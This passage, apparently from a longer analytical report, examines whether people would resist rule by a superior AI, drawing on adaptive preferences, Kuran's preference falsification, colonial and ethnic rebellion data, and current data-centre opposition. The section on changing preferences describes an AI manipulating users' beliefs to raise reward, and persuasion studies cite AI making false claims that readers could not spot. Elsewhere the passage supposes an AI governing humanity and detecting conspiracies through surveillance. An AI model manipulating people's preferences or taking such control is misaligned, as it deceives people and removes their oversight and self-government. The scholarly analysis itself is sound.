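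*The Evolution of Equality* (2024) offers a rival explanation. It traces the weaker forms of equality partly to everyone in a mobile band being able to leave, find food and get weapons, and it treats the stronger forms as a way of coping with the risk that foraging will fail. An AI that fed everybody would remove that risk, so people might stop insisting on strict equality, whereas Boehm's account implies that they would still object to being ruled. Both explanations could be partly true, since a band could value equality for its own sake and also depend on it for food.

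Boehm retells a story that bears on whom people refuse to submit to. The anthropologist Jean Briggs lived with the Utku, an Inuit band who disapproved of any show of temper and kept their distance from people who were too assertive. Some sportsmen flew in, borrowed the band's two canoes, ruined one and asked for the other. The Utku depended on the canoes for fishing and could not replace them. They resented the visitors in private but agreed to every request. Briggs angrily told the sportsmen's guide how much the canoes mattered. This put the owner on the spot, but the owner still lent the last canoe. The Utku then shunned Briggs for months, until somebody explained that she had been angry on their behalf.

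The Utku punished a member of their camp for speaking out of turn but gave way to strangers who were doing them real harm. One episode proves little, and the Utku may have wanted to go on trading with outsiders. Still, it suggests that people can watch closely for domination within their own group and not resist it from a far more powerful outsider. The earlier finding that losing a job to a robot hurts people's self-worth less than losing it to another person also suggests a weaker reaction to machines. Both make it doubtful that the wants Boehm and Anderson describe would lead people to resist a machine nearly as strongly as they resist each other.

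### How a want can fade

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster gave the classic account of how people come to want less. A fox who can't reach some grapes comes to think they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, one formed by adjusting one's wishes to what one can get. The change happens without the fox noticing, whereas a monk might deliberately train himself to want less. Elster also distinguishes adaptation from learning. Suppose a man moves from his village to the city and comes to like it better. He has learned something about the two places if he would still prefer the city after going back, but has only got used to where he was if he would soon prefer the village again.

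The man of seventy whom the AI keeps off his mountain might change as the fox did. He is furious in the first summer, but by the fifth he says that climbing is for fools, and he means it. His status cost *c* has fallen to zero, although he has no more control than before. Anyone who measured *c* then would conclude that he had lost nothing under the AI's rule, and in one sense that would be true. The unemployed villagers of Marienthal, who came to want less as their opportunities shrank, are the nearest thing to evidence that a whole community can change in this way, though they were also poor.

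People probably get used to some losses more easily than others. The mountain is a single loss that he can avoid thinking about, but the nurse has a new reason to mind after every shift, when she gets a score in front of her colleagues. If so, people might accept an AI that governed from a distance sooner than one that supervised them individually.

Even if nobody ever got used to the AI, the population would change. As an illustration, suppose that everyone lives to exactly 80, that births stay constant and that adulthood begins at 18. Then *t* years after the AI takes charge, the share of adults who were already adults under human government is

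(62 − *t*) / 62.

The share of people who have experienced self-rule would fall to half 31 years after it ends and to zero after 62. Everyone else would know self-rule from books and their parents. They might still want it, because people sometimes long for a freedom they have never had, but they would be judging it without experience. In some polls, younger people are more open to AI in government, which is consistent with this but could have other causes.

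An AI that was very good at medicine would slow this process by prolonging the lives of people who remembered ruling themselves. If people lived to 400, as they nearly do in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, those who remembered voting would remain a majority of adults for about 190 years.

### Why a quiet society may not be a contented one

The Utku hid their anger from the sportsmen, so an observer would have thought from their behaviour that they were glad to lend the canoes. The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, calls this preference falsification. People publicly state a preference they don't hold, because stating their true one would harm them. He uses it to explain why some revolutions surprise everyone.

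His main example is Iran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, a CIA study called the country an island of stability. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, predicted victory in public but told his associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. As late as that December, his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. After the revolution, observers readily explained why it had been inevitable.

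In Kuran's model, each person publicly supports either the government or the opposition. Let *x* be how strongly she privately favours the opposition, from 0 to 1, and let *S* be the share of the public that openly supports it. She joins the opposition when

*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*).

*F* and *f* are the rewards to her reputation from siding with the opposition and the government, respectively, and each grows with the size of that camp. *N* is the satisfaction of being honest, which increases as her public position gets closer to her private one. As *S* rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, so at some level of *S* she switches. The more she dislikes the government, the lower that level is. The benefits of a better government are not in the calculation, because one person's support makes almost no difference to whether she gets one.

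The idea of such a level, or threshold, comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), who used the example of a riot. Each rioter's risk of arrest falls as the riot grows, so cautious people join only when many others have.

Much can depend on one person. In an invented example, ten people live under an AI they all privately dislike, and each will join a protest once a certain number of others have joined.

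| Person | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in May | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Threshold in June | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

In May, A protests alone. B and C would each join only if two others were protesting, so they stay at home, and so does everyone else. Then something small happens to B, perhaps a rude message, and his threshold drops from 2 to 1. In June he joins A. Two protesters are enough for C to join, three are enough for D, and so on until all ten are protesting. Hardly any survey would have detected the change in the average threshold, which fell only from 4.6 to 4.5, and the other nine people have not changed their minds about anything.

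The May protest would have looked the same if nine of the ten had loved the AI, so quiet is weak evidence of consent. Suppose a contented population would be quiet in 99 years out of 100, and a resentful but cautious one in 90. An observer who initially thought the two equally likely should, after one quiet year, raise her estimate that the population is content from 50 per cent to about 52 per cent.

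Public calm isn't evidence of hidden hatred either. Kuran's model can fit calm and revolt equally well, which makes it hard to test except after the event. Surprising revolutions also attract more study than the many regimes whose people really were content. The model also implies that a government's most bitter opponents will protest first, but in Egypt in 2011, moderates began the protests and the Muslim Brotherhood, among the regime's harshest critics, joined late.

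How common preference falsification would be under a superior AI depends on what people would lose by complaining. The AI in the central case might punish nobody, but in Kuran's model part of the pressure to falsify preferences comes from other people, who reward one another for taking the same side. For example, a man who called the AI a tyrant might lose his friends if he lived in a town where it had cured many families' children.

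*Now out of Never*, which applies Kuran's idea to the revolutions of 1989, argues that East Europeans misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising. A superior AI would probably be harder to surprise than the Shah was, because it might infer people's private views from their messages, purchases and sleep. It might then know everyone's threshold while the ten people knew only their own, and it could keep the peace by apologising to B.

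### When the ruler can change what people want

Elster's fox changes his own mind, while Kuran's citizens only hide what they think. A superior AI could also change people's preferences directly, including the ones they use to judge its rule. It could lower *c* instead of making up for it, perhaps without anyone intending it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how this could happen. Researchers usually model an AI as choosing a series of actions to earn the highest total reward, as measured by a fixed function that represents what the user wants. In this paper, the function can change over time with the user's cognitive state, meaning the preferences, beliefs and moods that affect how the user judges things. The AI's actions can change that state.

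In their example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. He hates this at first, so the first step counts as −100. Once he becomes a believer he loves it, and each further step counts as +100. If the AI maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at the time, it changes him, because the total is positive by the third step. It does this without being told to manipulate him, because changing him is the easiest way to please him.

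They also prove a more general result for a simple class of cases, in which a person has one of two sets of preferences and the AI can permanently switch him to the other. If his long-run average satisfaction would be higher after the switch than it could ever be without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead and maximises satisfaction in this way will make the switch. A ruling AI would plan far ahead, so if citizens who wanted to govern themselves could never be fully happy under it, and citizens who didn't could be, it would have a reason to produce the second kind. Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably prevent manipulation, because some kinds, such as clickbait, are rewarded immediately.

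All this assumes that the AI can change people. The best evidence on how well current systems can do so comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that in a control group, who chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

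Ordinary people shifted opinions by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted them by 8.3 points after about eight hours of paid preparation on topics they had chosen themselves. The AI averaged 13.9 points across the first two experiments, and none of the 275 human persuaders exceeded that average. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21p, compared with about 7p for talking to a professional fundraiser.

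The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The total number of claims predicted its success better than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly could not tell when its information was false.

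Most of the effect of a single conversation wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a superior AI would talk to people every day, perhaps from childhood, and no experiment has tested what that would do. The experiments were also about ordinary policies, and a wish not to have a master may be much harder to change by argument than an opinion about taxes. The results show that current AI persuades strangers better than the best available humans, but they are far from showing that it could make a population content with its place.

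### Whose preferences should count?

Suppose people object to being ruled by an AI, the AI changes their minds, and eighty years later nearly everyone approves. Whether the AI has done well depends on whether we ask the people who first objected or those who later approve. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for such cases and find a serious fault in every one.

The AI could act on the preferences people had before it influenced them. This seems to remove the AI's incentive to manipulate them, but it binds people to what they, or their grandparents, once wanted, even if they later have good reasons to think differently. It can also make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man whose great ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he then hates, and keeps him in it.

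People often judge better in hindsight, which is a reason to go by the preferences they end up with. But doing so lets the AI do anything to people as long as they are grateful afterwards. Going instead by what people feel at each moment gives the AI the same incentive it had with Bob.

Another possibility is to ask what people would have come to want if the AI had left them alone. This allows people's preferences to change, but not to improve through the AI's influence. It might work for a new app, where users can be compared with non-users. But after eighty years of AI government, nobody would know what people would have wanted without it.

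One could also choose a single set of preferences as the right one, such as those people would have if they were free of bias. Someone would then have to determine what those preferences were. The AI would be the best qualified to do this, but it would also have the most at stake in the answer.

The most cautious rule that Carroll and colleagues consider is one they propose themselves. It allows the AI to follow a plan π only if

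*EU*<sub>θ</sub>(π) ≥ *EU*<sub>θ</sub>(doing nothing) for every θ,

where θ is any state of mind that the person could reach and *EU*<sub>θ</sub> is how good the plan looks from that state. Everyone he is or might become has a veto. In Bob's case the only plan that passes is to do nothing, and a whole society, with far more people to disagree, would probably fare no better. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes that this kind of caution becomes trivial without some further view about which changes in preference are good ones.

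A remark by Carroll and colleagues may suggest where to look for such a view. They note that the same numbers can also describe a case in which the influence seems welcome. A girl might hate practising the piano at first and later be delighted that her teacher insisted. If her numbers are identical to Bob's, the difference between the two cases must lie in how the change came about, for example in whether the teacher was honest and whether the girl could have quit.

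By that standard, how a person reached a preference matters more than whether it came before or after the AI's influence. The person must have had true information and a real chance to decide otherwise. Citizens who had lived under both kinds of government and argued with capable critics of the AI would be good judges of its rule, even if they ended up approving of it, unlike people who had never heard a serious argument against it. But the AI would argue better than its critics. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that holding it to human speed would reduce this advantage for present systems, but a superior AI might also choose its arguments better.

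### What stability would mean for conflict

If the desires for status and control are universal, some people in every country would object to the AI from the start, and introducing it first in places with a reputation for deference would not avoid trouble. If only some people have a strong desire for control, much of the early conflict would be between them and those who would happily let the AI decide. Universality alone implies little about later generations, because a universal desire can still be weak.

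The persistence of people's desire to rule themselves matters more over several generations. If each generation minds the AI's rule as much as the one before, a revolt could come as easily in the hundredth year of that rule as in the twentieth. If the desire fades, the danger is mostly in the first few decades, while many adults still remember ruling themselves.

The fading of these preferences could make those decades more violent, though. People who thought self-government was worth fighting for, but expected their children to stop caring about it, would have a reason to fight soon, because they couldn't leave the cause to the next generation. People who minded only their own humiliation would have no such reason, and might prefer to grow old in comfort.

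What people want affects whom they would fight. If they mainly want rank among other people, the first generation would quarrel over who lost his position and who had the AI's favour. Their descendants would compete for whatever honours the new society offered, and few would gain anything by attacking the AI. If people instead can't bear to have anything above them, honours wouldn't satisfy them, and their resentment could grow as the AI improved.

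The evidence for a lasting desire for respect from other people is fairly strong. The desire for control seems to depend more on circumstances, and nobody has shown that people mind being outranked by a machine as much as by a person. If this is right, the risk of people fighting the AI would be highest in the first generation to live under it and would then decline, while people would keep competing with one another for rank indefinitely.

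## What does the history of subordinate groups show?

Experiments with AI managers last a few hours, but some human groups have lived under others for centuries. Their history shows how people act when their low position looks permanent and they can be killed for refusing it. Some groups fought but many did not, and researchers have tried to explain why.

### Foreign rulers whom people accepted

In *Alien Rule* (2013), the sociologist Michael Hechter argues that people can come to see foreign rule as legitimate if it is effective and fair. He considers rule effective if it provides a growing economy and public services suited to the people's culture, and fair if the rulers follow just procedures. His definition of alien rule covers colonies, military occupations and even some companies and families, so it would probably include rule by a superior AI.

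One of his cases compares two Japanese colonies. Japan took Taiwan from China in 1895, annexed Korea in 1910, and kept both until 1945. The colonies had a lot in common, but Koreans resisted much more. In March 1919, crowds all over Korea demonstrated for independence, and Japanese forces killed at least several hundred people. Taiwanese guerrillas fought the Japanese in the early years, but by the 1920s the island's best-known political movement was petitioning Tokyo for an elected assembly.

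Hechter explains the difference in terms of supply and demand. The supply of people willing to resist depends on the native elite, whose members are likely to organise everybody else if the new rulers strip them of their authority and give them little reason to cooperate. The demand for independence depends on how fairly and effectively the foreigners govern. In Korea, Japan abolished a kingdom with its own court and a hereditary class of officials. Taiwan had been a frontier province under officials from the mainland, so fewer local people lost a high position, and those who hated the new regime most could leave for China. Resistance also tends to be greatest early in foreign rule, which agrees with the earlier suggestion that the first generation under an AI would be the most dangerous.

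Comparing two colonies can't establish which of these causes mattered most. Koreans had governed themselves for centuries and might have wanted independence back however well Japan treated them. Taiwan was relatively quiet, but many people there may have hidden their real preferences. Foreign rulers also don't typically treat their subjects well. In a later essay, Hechter (2021) discusses the famines that struck Ireland in the nineteenth century and Ukraine in the twentieth.

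The AI in the central case would easily pass Hechter's test of effectiveness, and could pass the test of fairness if it were impartial among people. Its effect on elites is more worrying, because it would take the final say away from every government, court and company board. In this respect, the whole world would resemble Korea more than Taiwan.

People may also object to foreign rule simply because it is foreign, but this objection may be fairly recent. In the book's conclusion, Hechter writes that foreign rule is at least as old as ancient Egypt, and that its legitimacy began to weaken only in the seventeenth century, when liberals claimed that individuals have a right to determine their own lives. Horne, Ben-Nun Bloom and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Legitimacy of Alien Rulers* that little evidence supports the usual assumption that foreign rulers lack legitimacy. If the objection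 depends on a modern idea, people could stop believing that idea. But the Jews of Judaea rebelled against Rome long before liberalism, so the idea can't be the only reason people object to foreign rule.

### Groups without a share of power

A much larger study, *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (Cederman, Wimmer and Min, 2010), suggests that exclusion from government itself raises the risk of rebellion. It covered every ethnic group that mattered in national politics in 155 countries from 1946 to 2005. Nearly a hundred specialists helped the researchers judge whether each group's leaders controlled the national government, shared power in it or had no part in it. The researchers then recorded each time an organisation began fighting in a group's name, counting only conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths in a year.

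The data cover 29,519 group-years, each representing one group in one year. The results below exclude groups that controlled the government and so could not rebel against it.

| Position of the group | Group-years | Conflicts begun | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior partner in government | 2,884 | 9 | 0.31% |
| Junior partner in government | 5,357 | 18 | 0.34% |
| Regional autonomy only | 5,433 | 13 | 0.24% |
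| No power, but no deliberate discrimination | 7,482 | 45 | 0.60% |
| Deliberate discrimination | 4,506 | 42 | 0.93% |
| Territory declared independent | 476 | 19 | 3.99% |

Taken together, the excluded groups (the last four rows) began a conflict in 0.66 per cent of years, about twice the rate for groups that shared power. After Cederman and colleagues adjusted for other differences, such as group size and national wealth, the excluded groups were about three times as likely to rebel.

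Rebellion was still rare. At a constant risk of 0.66 per cent a year, an excluded group would have about a one in three chance of starting a conflict within sixty years. Most excluded groups would therefore go two generations without a war, although many were poor and suffered discrimination.

The low rate of conflict among groups with regional autonomy may partly reflect where those groups live, so it may not show that an AI could reduce conflict by letting towns and provinces run themselves. After the same adjustments, these groups' estimated odds of conflict were more than twice those of senior partners in government, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true difference could be zero or very large.

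The study also suggests that making excluded people richer may not be enough to keep the peace. Richer countries had fewer ethnic conflicts, but when the researchers compared each country only with itself at other times, the effect of income disappeared while the effect of exclusion stayed just as large. The study can't isolate the effect of lost status, though, because a group outside government often loses not only prestige but also jobs, public services and fair trials, which the AI in the central case would provide to everyone.

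Hindsight may also have biased the data, because the specialists knew which groups had later rebelled and may have been quicker to call those groups excluded.

### Losing a high position

Recent loss of power had a stronger effect than exclusion. Cederman and colleagues estimate that a group whose position had fallen within the past two years was 5.3 times as likely to enter a conflict, compared with 2.4 times for a group with a history of conflict. Multiplying the average excluded group's risk by 5.3 would give about 3.5 per cent a year.

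A group may react to even a small loss of status. Gnassingbé Eyadéma, the president of Togo, had long favoured his own Kabré people in the army and the administration. In 1991 he had to agree to share power. The Kabré lost their dominance but were still the senior partners in the new government. Later that year, Eyadéma and his allies in the army launched a coup.

Petersen (2002), in *Understanding Ethnic Violence*, suggests why a fall in rank matters so much. He compares fear, hatred, resentment and rage as motives for ethnic violence in Eastern Europe, from the Russian revolution of 1905 to the collapse of Yugoslavia. He asks which motive best explains when the violence came and whom people attacked. A frightened group would presumably attack whoever threatened it, but a resentful one would attack a group whose rank it thought was unjustly high. Petersen finds that resentment fits best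 in a variety of cases, though the other motives also played a part.

Petersen's evidence comes from important episodes of ethnic conflict, so it can show what angry people were angry about, but not how often people lose rank and do nothing. Petersen also says the resentment story seems especially suited to Eastern Europe, where modernizing rural majorities used violence and discriminatory laws to establish themselves as the dominant group.

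If a superior AI arrived, everyone who now has a share in government would lose position, and going by these findings, the years just after that loss would be the most dangerous. But the Kabré officers could reasonably hope to regain their dominance, and people who understood how capable the AI was would have much less hope of that. They might therefore feel the same resentment without having the same reason to act on it.

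### How often resentment leads to protest

Relative deprivation is the feeling of being unjustly worse off than somebody else. The term comes from surveys of American soldiers in the Second World War. Men in the Army Air Corps were more frustrated about promotion than men in the military police, although the Air Corps promoted its men much faster. The sociologist Samuel Stouffer suggested that the airmen compared themselves with other airmen, many of whom had already been promoted, rather than with the military police.

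*A Meta-Analytic Critique of Relative Deprivation* (Smith, Pettigrew and colleagues, 2012) combined 210 studies of this feeling, with 186,073 participants. The feeling's correlation with collective action, which included protest and approval of political violence, was only about 0.15, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was higher, at 0.20, in studies that asked people how they felt about their group's position compared with another group's.

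Suppose half the people in a town feel their group is unjustly worse off, and half the town joins a protest. If the correlation between feeling this way and protesting is 0.20, 60 per cent of the aggrieved would join, and so would 40 per cent of the others. An observer who used these feelings to predict who will protest would do better than chance, but would still be wrong about two people in five.

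The correlation is somewhat larger in better-designed tests, averaging 0.23 in the best ones across all outcomes, including health and crime as well as protest. But most of the studies questioned people only once, so they can't show that the feeling came first. Some people may join a protest because a friend asks them to, and learn there how badly off they are.

The weak correlation is consistent with the large effects that Cederman and colleagues found, because a rare event can become three or five times as likely and still be rare. Angry people also need leaders, money and weapons to rebel.

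Culture also affects how much the feeling of relative deprivation matters. Smith, Ryan and colleagues (2018), in *Cultural Values Moderate the Impact of Relative Deprivation*, compared results from 31 countries and found that this feeling predicted outcomes such as collective action more strongly in individualistic countries. So even if people everywhere want respect, losing it may produce more protest in those countries than in others.

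The most important condition for resentment under a superior AI is that people must think their disadvantage is undeserved. Smith and colleagues note that people who regard a lower position as legitimate are unlikely to resent it, even when they see it clearly. Smith and Huo (2014) add that the size of the gap matters less than how people explain it and whether they think anything can be done about it.

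### What people do instead of rebelling

The political scientist James Scott came to think that he and his colleagues were paying too much attention to peasant rebellions. *Weapons of the Weak* (Scott, 1985) argues that such rebellions are rare and that the authorities crush nearly all of them. Even a successful revolution usually leaves peasants with a stronger state that can take more from them. Historians notice revolts partly because officials wrote about peasants mainly when the peasants were a threat.

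Most of the struggle is what Scott calls everyday resistance, which means small acts of non-compliance that need little planning and avoid a direct challenge. People work slowly, pretend not to understand, steal a little grain, desert from the army or hide part of the harvest from the tax collector. Together these acts can do serious damage. In the American Civil War, nearly 250,000 white men deserted from the Confederate army or avoided joining it, while slaves ran away or worked as little as they could. Scott thinks this unorganised resistance was a large part of why the Confederacy collapsed.

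Scott's evidence comes mainly from fourteen months of fieldwork between 1978 and 1980 in a Malaysian rice village of about seventy households, which he calls Sedaka. Poor villagers there were polite to rich landowners in public and insulted them in private. If a rich man invited them to a feast, they might come, eat quickly and leave. An old man who spoke badly of one landowner begged Scott not to repeat it, for fear of retaliation.

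One village may be unusual, but *Everyday Forms of Peasant Resistance* applies Scott's ideas to seven other countries, including Poland, India and Zimbabwe, and describes open defiance by subordinate groups as usually suicidal. According to *Everyday forms of resistance in theory and practice*, a later assessment of Scott's work, what quieter methods achieve still needs research, and they can help preserve an unequal relationship as well as undermine it. A tenant who steals enough rice to get by may have less reason to demand a lower rent.

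Scott's work therefore supports the earlier conclusion from the experiments with AI managers that compliance isn't consent. It also counts against the last step of the simple argument for conflict, because many peasants had lost land and income as well as respect, and they still rarely rebelled.

### How an AI would differ from past rulers

All of this evidence is about humans ruling other humans. A superior AI would differ from a human ruling class in at least four ways that affect the chance of revolt.

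Past rulers were few, so like Mill's king they depended on the obedience of the people they ruled. A regime could fall when these people deserted it, as the Confederacy did. A superior AI that used machines instead of people would not fall this way, so a revolt against it would be less likely to succeed and therefore less likely to start.

The AI would also have excluded the largest group in history. Cederman and colleagues found that larger excluded groups rebelled more often, and they give two reasons. Larger groups have more recruits and resources, and excluding a large part of the population seems more scandalous. Extra recruits would help little against an AI that could build machines faster than people could train soldiers. But the exclusion would still seem scandalous, which might draw more people into a revolt if one began. Overall, the difference in numbers still makes revolt less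 likely.

The second difference is that past rulers needed the labour of the people under them. Scott describes everyday resistance as a struggle with those who want labour, food, taxes, rent or interest from the peasantry. An AI with its own robots would want none of these, so some of the oldest causes of revolt would disappear. But people would also lose their main source of influence, because the AI would be no worse off if the chemist stopped work in protest.

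Sedaka gives some idea of what this might be like. Combine-harvesters arrived in the area in 1976 and eliminated about two-thirds of the paid work available to small farmers and landless labourers. The richest landowners already needed little from the poor, so a bad reputation did them little harm. Poor villagers talked of being "pushed aside". Scott reports that they blamed the neighbours who hired the machines more than the distant companies that owned them, partly because they had some hope of influencing their neighbours. Their few victories, such as persuading some farmers to keep hiring harvest workers when they could, were small and probably temporary.

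So revolt would be less likely once an AI no longer needed human labour, but it might be more likely shortly before then. People who could see that their labour would soon be worthless would have a reason to use their influence while they still had it. Theorists of bargaining and war have studied this problem in detail.

Past rulers were also no cleverer than the people they ruled. They often claimed to be, on grounds of birth, race or civilisation, but a servant who kept the master's accounts could see that this was false. A superior AI could show every day that it was cleverer. If people thought this justified its position, they would resent it less, as research on relative deprivation implies. The AI could also discover most conspiracies early and settle grievances before they spread. This is probably the strongest of the four reasons to expect fewer revolts.

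The Collective Intelligence Project's survey suggests that many people distinguish between being better at a job and deserving the right to rule. They could therefore admit that an AI is superior and still resent its rule.

The other weakness concerns everyday resistance, which depends on rulers not knowing exactly what their subjects do. A human landlord can't watch every field, but an AI might notice every delay and false excuse. If it punished them all, people would have to choose between real obedience and open defiance, and Scott thinks peasants who abandon quieter methods for open defiance are usually desperate. A wiser AI would leave people some room to cheat, much as Asimov's Machines allowed for executives who ignored their advice.

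Resentment can harm people even if it never leads to revolt. Smith and Huo report that relative deprivation is particularly harmful to health and well-being when people think their situation is undeserved and can't be changed. Someone who resented the AI but saw no chance of removing it would fit that description, and might become ill or depressed instead of rebelling.

Finally, past rulers were human and an AI would not be, which could make people either more or less likto resist it. Cederman and colleagues trace many ethnic conflicts to the modern principle that people should have rulers of their own kind, a wish that Berlin also described. A ruling AI would violate this principle for everyone, but it would also spare people the usual insult of seeing another human group on top. People might not compare themselves with a machine, just as the airmen did not compare themselves with the police.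 Scott cites the sociologist Georg Simmel's observation that workers became less bitter towards employers once they blamed their conditions on impersonal economic forces. People who came to see the AI as a similarly impersonal force would probably be less inclined to fight it.

On the other hand, subordinate people have sometimes been able to join their rulers. Rome gave citizenship to many of the peoples it conquered, and some of their descendants became senators and even emperors. Smith and colleagues cite research showing that people feel more deprived as a group when they can't move into the group above them. No one could join the AI's rank unless humans could enhance their own minds to its level, so an ambitious person who might have sought promotion in Rome would not have that alternative to resentment. We can't tell from history whether this would outweigh the milder insult, because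 no human group has yet had a ruler of another species.

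## What forms would resistance take, and against whom?

People already resist AI, although no AI rules them yet. They refuse to use it, trick it, vote against data centers and, in rare cases, attack the people who promote it. Nearly every target so far has been a person, a company or property, so resistance to a superior AI might not reach the AI itself.

### Refusing AI

In 2023 about 11,500 film and television writers in the Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI. Under the contract that ended the strike, a studio can't make a writer use AI, though a writer may choose to use it if the studio agrees. The writers wanted to keep the decision for themselves, along with their pay and credits, but didn't demand a ban on AI.

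Some people refuse AI even when it costs them money. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people bet on forecasts from an algorithm or a human. Those who had watched the algorithm make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. In a later study by the same researchers, people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly, so they seem to want some control, but not much.

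Refusal works best when the other side needs something from the people who refuse. Studios needed scripts, so they had to negotiate with the writers who went on strike. A superior AI that didn't need human labour would have no such reason to negotiate. People could still ignore its advice on personal matters, such as what a man of seventy eats for breakfast, but the residents of a town couldn't opt out of a traffic code it set.

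### Gaming the software

Workers managed by an algorithm can't easily refuse to deal with it, so they look for ways around it. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020), a review of the research, found that employers use algorithms to direct, evaluate and discipline workers, and that workers resist through what it calls "algoactivism". Individual workers ignore the software's instructions, feed it information that improves their scores, or make private arrangements with customers. Workers also act collectively by organising online, campaigning against unfair algorithms and going to court.

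In 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport were working together to raise fares. Several times a night, drivers waiting for passengers all switched off their apps for a minute or two. The software detected too few available drivers and raised the fare. The drivers then switched their apps back on and took the better-paid trips.

The trick works only if the software can't tell a real shortage of drivers from a staged one. A superior AI would be able to tell, and if it had its own vehicles, it wouldn't need the drivers to log back in. The airport drivers also wanted higher fares, so their success is weak evidence about whether they minded taking orders from an app.

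Gaming the system can even make people more content with it. Lindsey Cameron spent seven years studying ride-hailing drivers for *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job* (2024). Some drivers mostly followed the app's suggestions and others manipulated it, but both groups came to see themselves as skilful people making their own choices, and both kept working hard for the company. If the nurse raised her score by seeing the easiest patients first, she might resent the AI less because she would have won something from it.

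### Votes and local vetoes

The largest organised resistance to AI so far is the American campaign against data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. Data Center Watch, a research firm that tracks the campaign, reports in *Q1 2026* (2026) that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion between January and March, roughly as much as in all of 2025. According to Fortune (2026), the firm counted 396 active opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later.

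Growth then slowed. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) gives the firm's figures for April to June, when there were 843 groups and the value of disrupted projects was about half that of the previous quarter. A few very large projects could account for much of the difference, and "blocked or delayed" covers both cancelled projects and ones that will open late. Opponents still held 142 protests in 42 states over one weekend in July.

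State legislators responded quickly, filing more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban, and New York later began a moratorium on the largest new centres. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes a county in Arkansas that banned new centres through 2031 because its water supply was limited, though nobody had proposed to build one there.

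On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that they chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them. The exception, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), was in Harwood, North Dakota. Many of the measures only cap a centre's electricity use, typically at 25 megawatts, or pause building for a fixed period such as 180 days, so this was not a vote to abolish AI. The places that held these votes were also presumably more hostile to data centres than most.

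It is harder to tell whether the issue wins elections for candidates. In September, Data Center Watch found limited evidence that it consistently did. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes Democrats in Texas who campaigned against data centres and won the races for governor and senator, but voters could have chosen them for many other reasons.

Voters' reasons were mostly practical. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists the cost of electricity, local control and the speed of construction. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock rural Texans had noticed that the people closing their schools for lack of money were giving billions to data centres. Yet Fortune (2026) cites a finding that only 8 per cent of Americans who oppose data centres live near one. The rest may worry about their bills or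 about where the next one will be built, but some may be opposing data centres as a way to object to AI itself, because they rarely get to vote on AI directly.

The wish for local control is closest to the complaint people would have if an AI governed them. A growing number of communities wanted a direct say over big projects, as the residents did over their road. They were resisting companies and councils, though, so the votes show that people mind losing control over decisions about their town, but not whether they would mind more or less if an AI made those decisions.

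These methods have worked because officials obey the law and voters can replace them. In the central case, voters could only advise the AI, so people would lose the peaceful form of resistance that has achieved the most.

### Breaking machines

The best quantitative evidence on machine-breaking comes from Caprettini and Voth's *Rage against the Machines* (2020), a study of the English Swing riots. Threshing, or beating the grain out of harvested crops, had given farm labourers much of their winter work until farmers began to buy machines for it. In 1830 labourers across the south and east of England smashed threshing machines, set fire to barns and demanded higher wages. They often sent threatening letters signed "Captain Swing".

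Caprettini and Voth used newspaper advertisements to find out which parishes had threshing machines, and compared this with records of nearly 3,000 incidents. Riots were about twice as likely in parishes with a machine. But farmers might have bought machines where labourers were already troublesome, so the researchers also looked at soil. Early machines worked best on wheat, which suits heavy soil, so farmers on heavy soil had a reason to buy one whether or not their labourers were troublesome. Parishes with heavy soil had more machines and more riots. This makes it much more plausible that the machines caused riots, though it assumes that heavy soil didn't lead to riots in some other way.

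The machines led to less rioting where labourers could find other work, and more where the enclosure of common land had already made them poor. If lost income drove the riots this much, people an AI provided for would have much less reason to break its machines.

According to Hobsbawm and Rudé's *Captain Swing* (1969), the labourers killed nobody during the riots, but the courts had 19 of them executed and sent about 500 to Australia. Hobsbawm and Rudé nevertheless thought the riots had succeeded better than other machine-breaking of the century, because threshing machines didn't come back on the old scale. A society that relied on an AI for its food and medicine could not give it up as easily as a farmer could go back to hand threshing, and saboteurs would deprive their neighbours of medical care.

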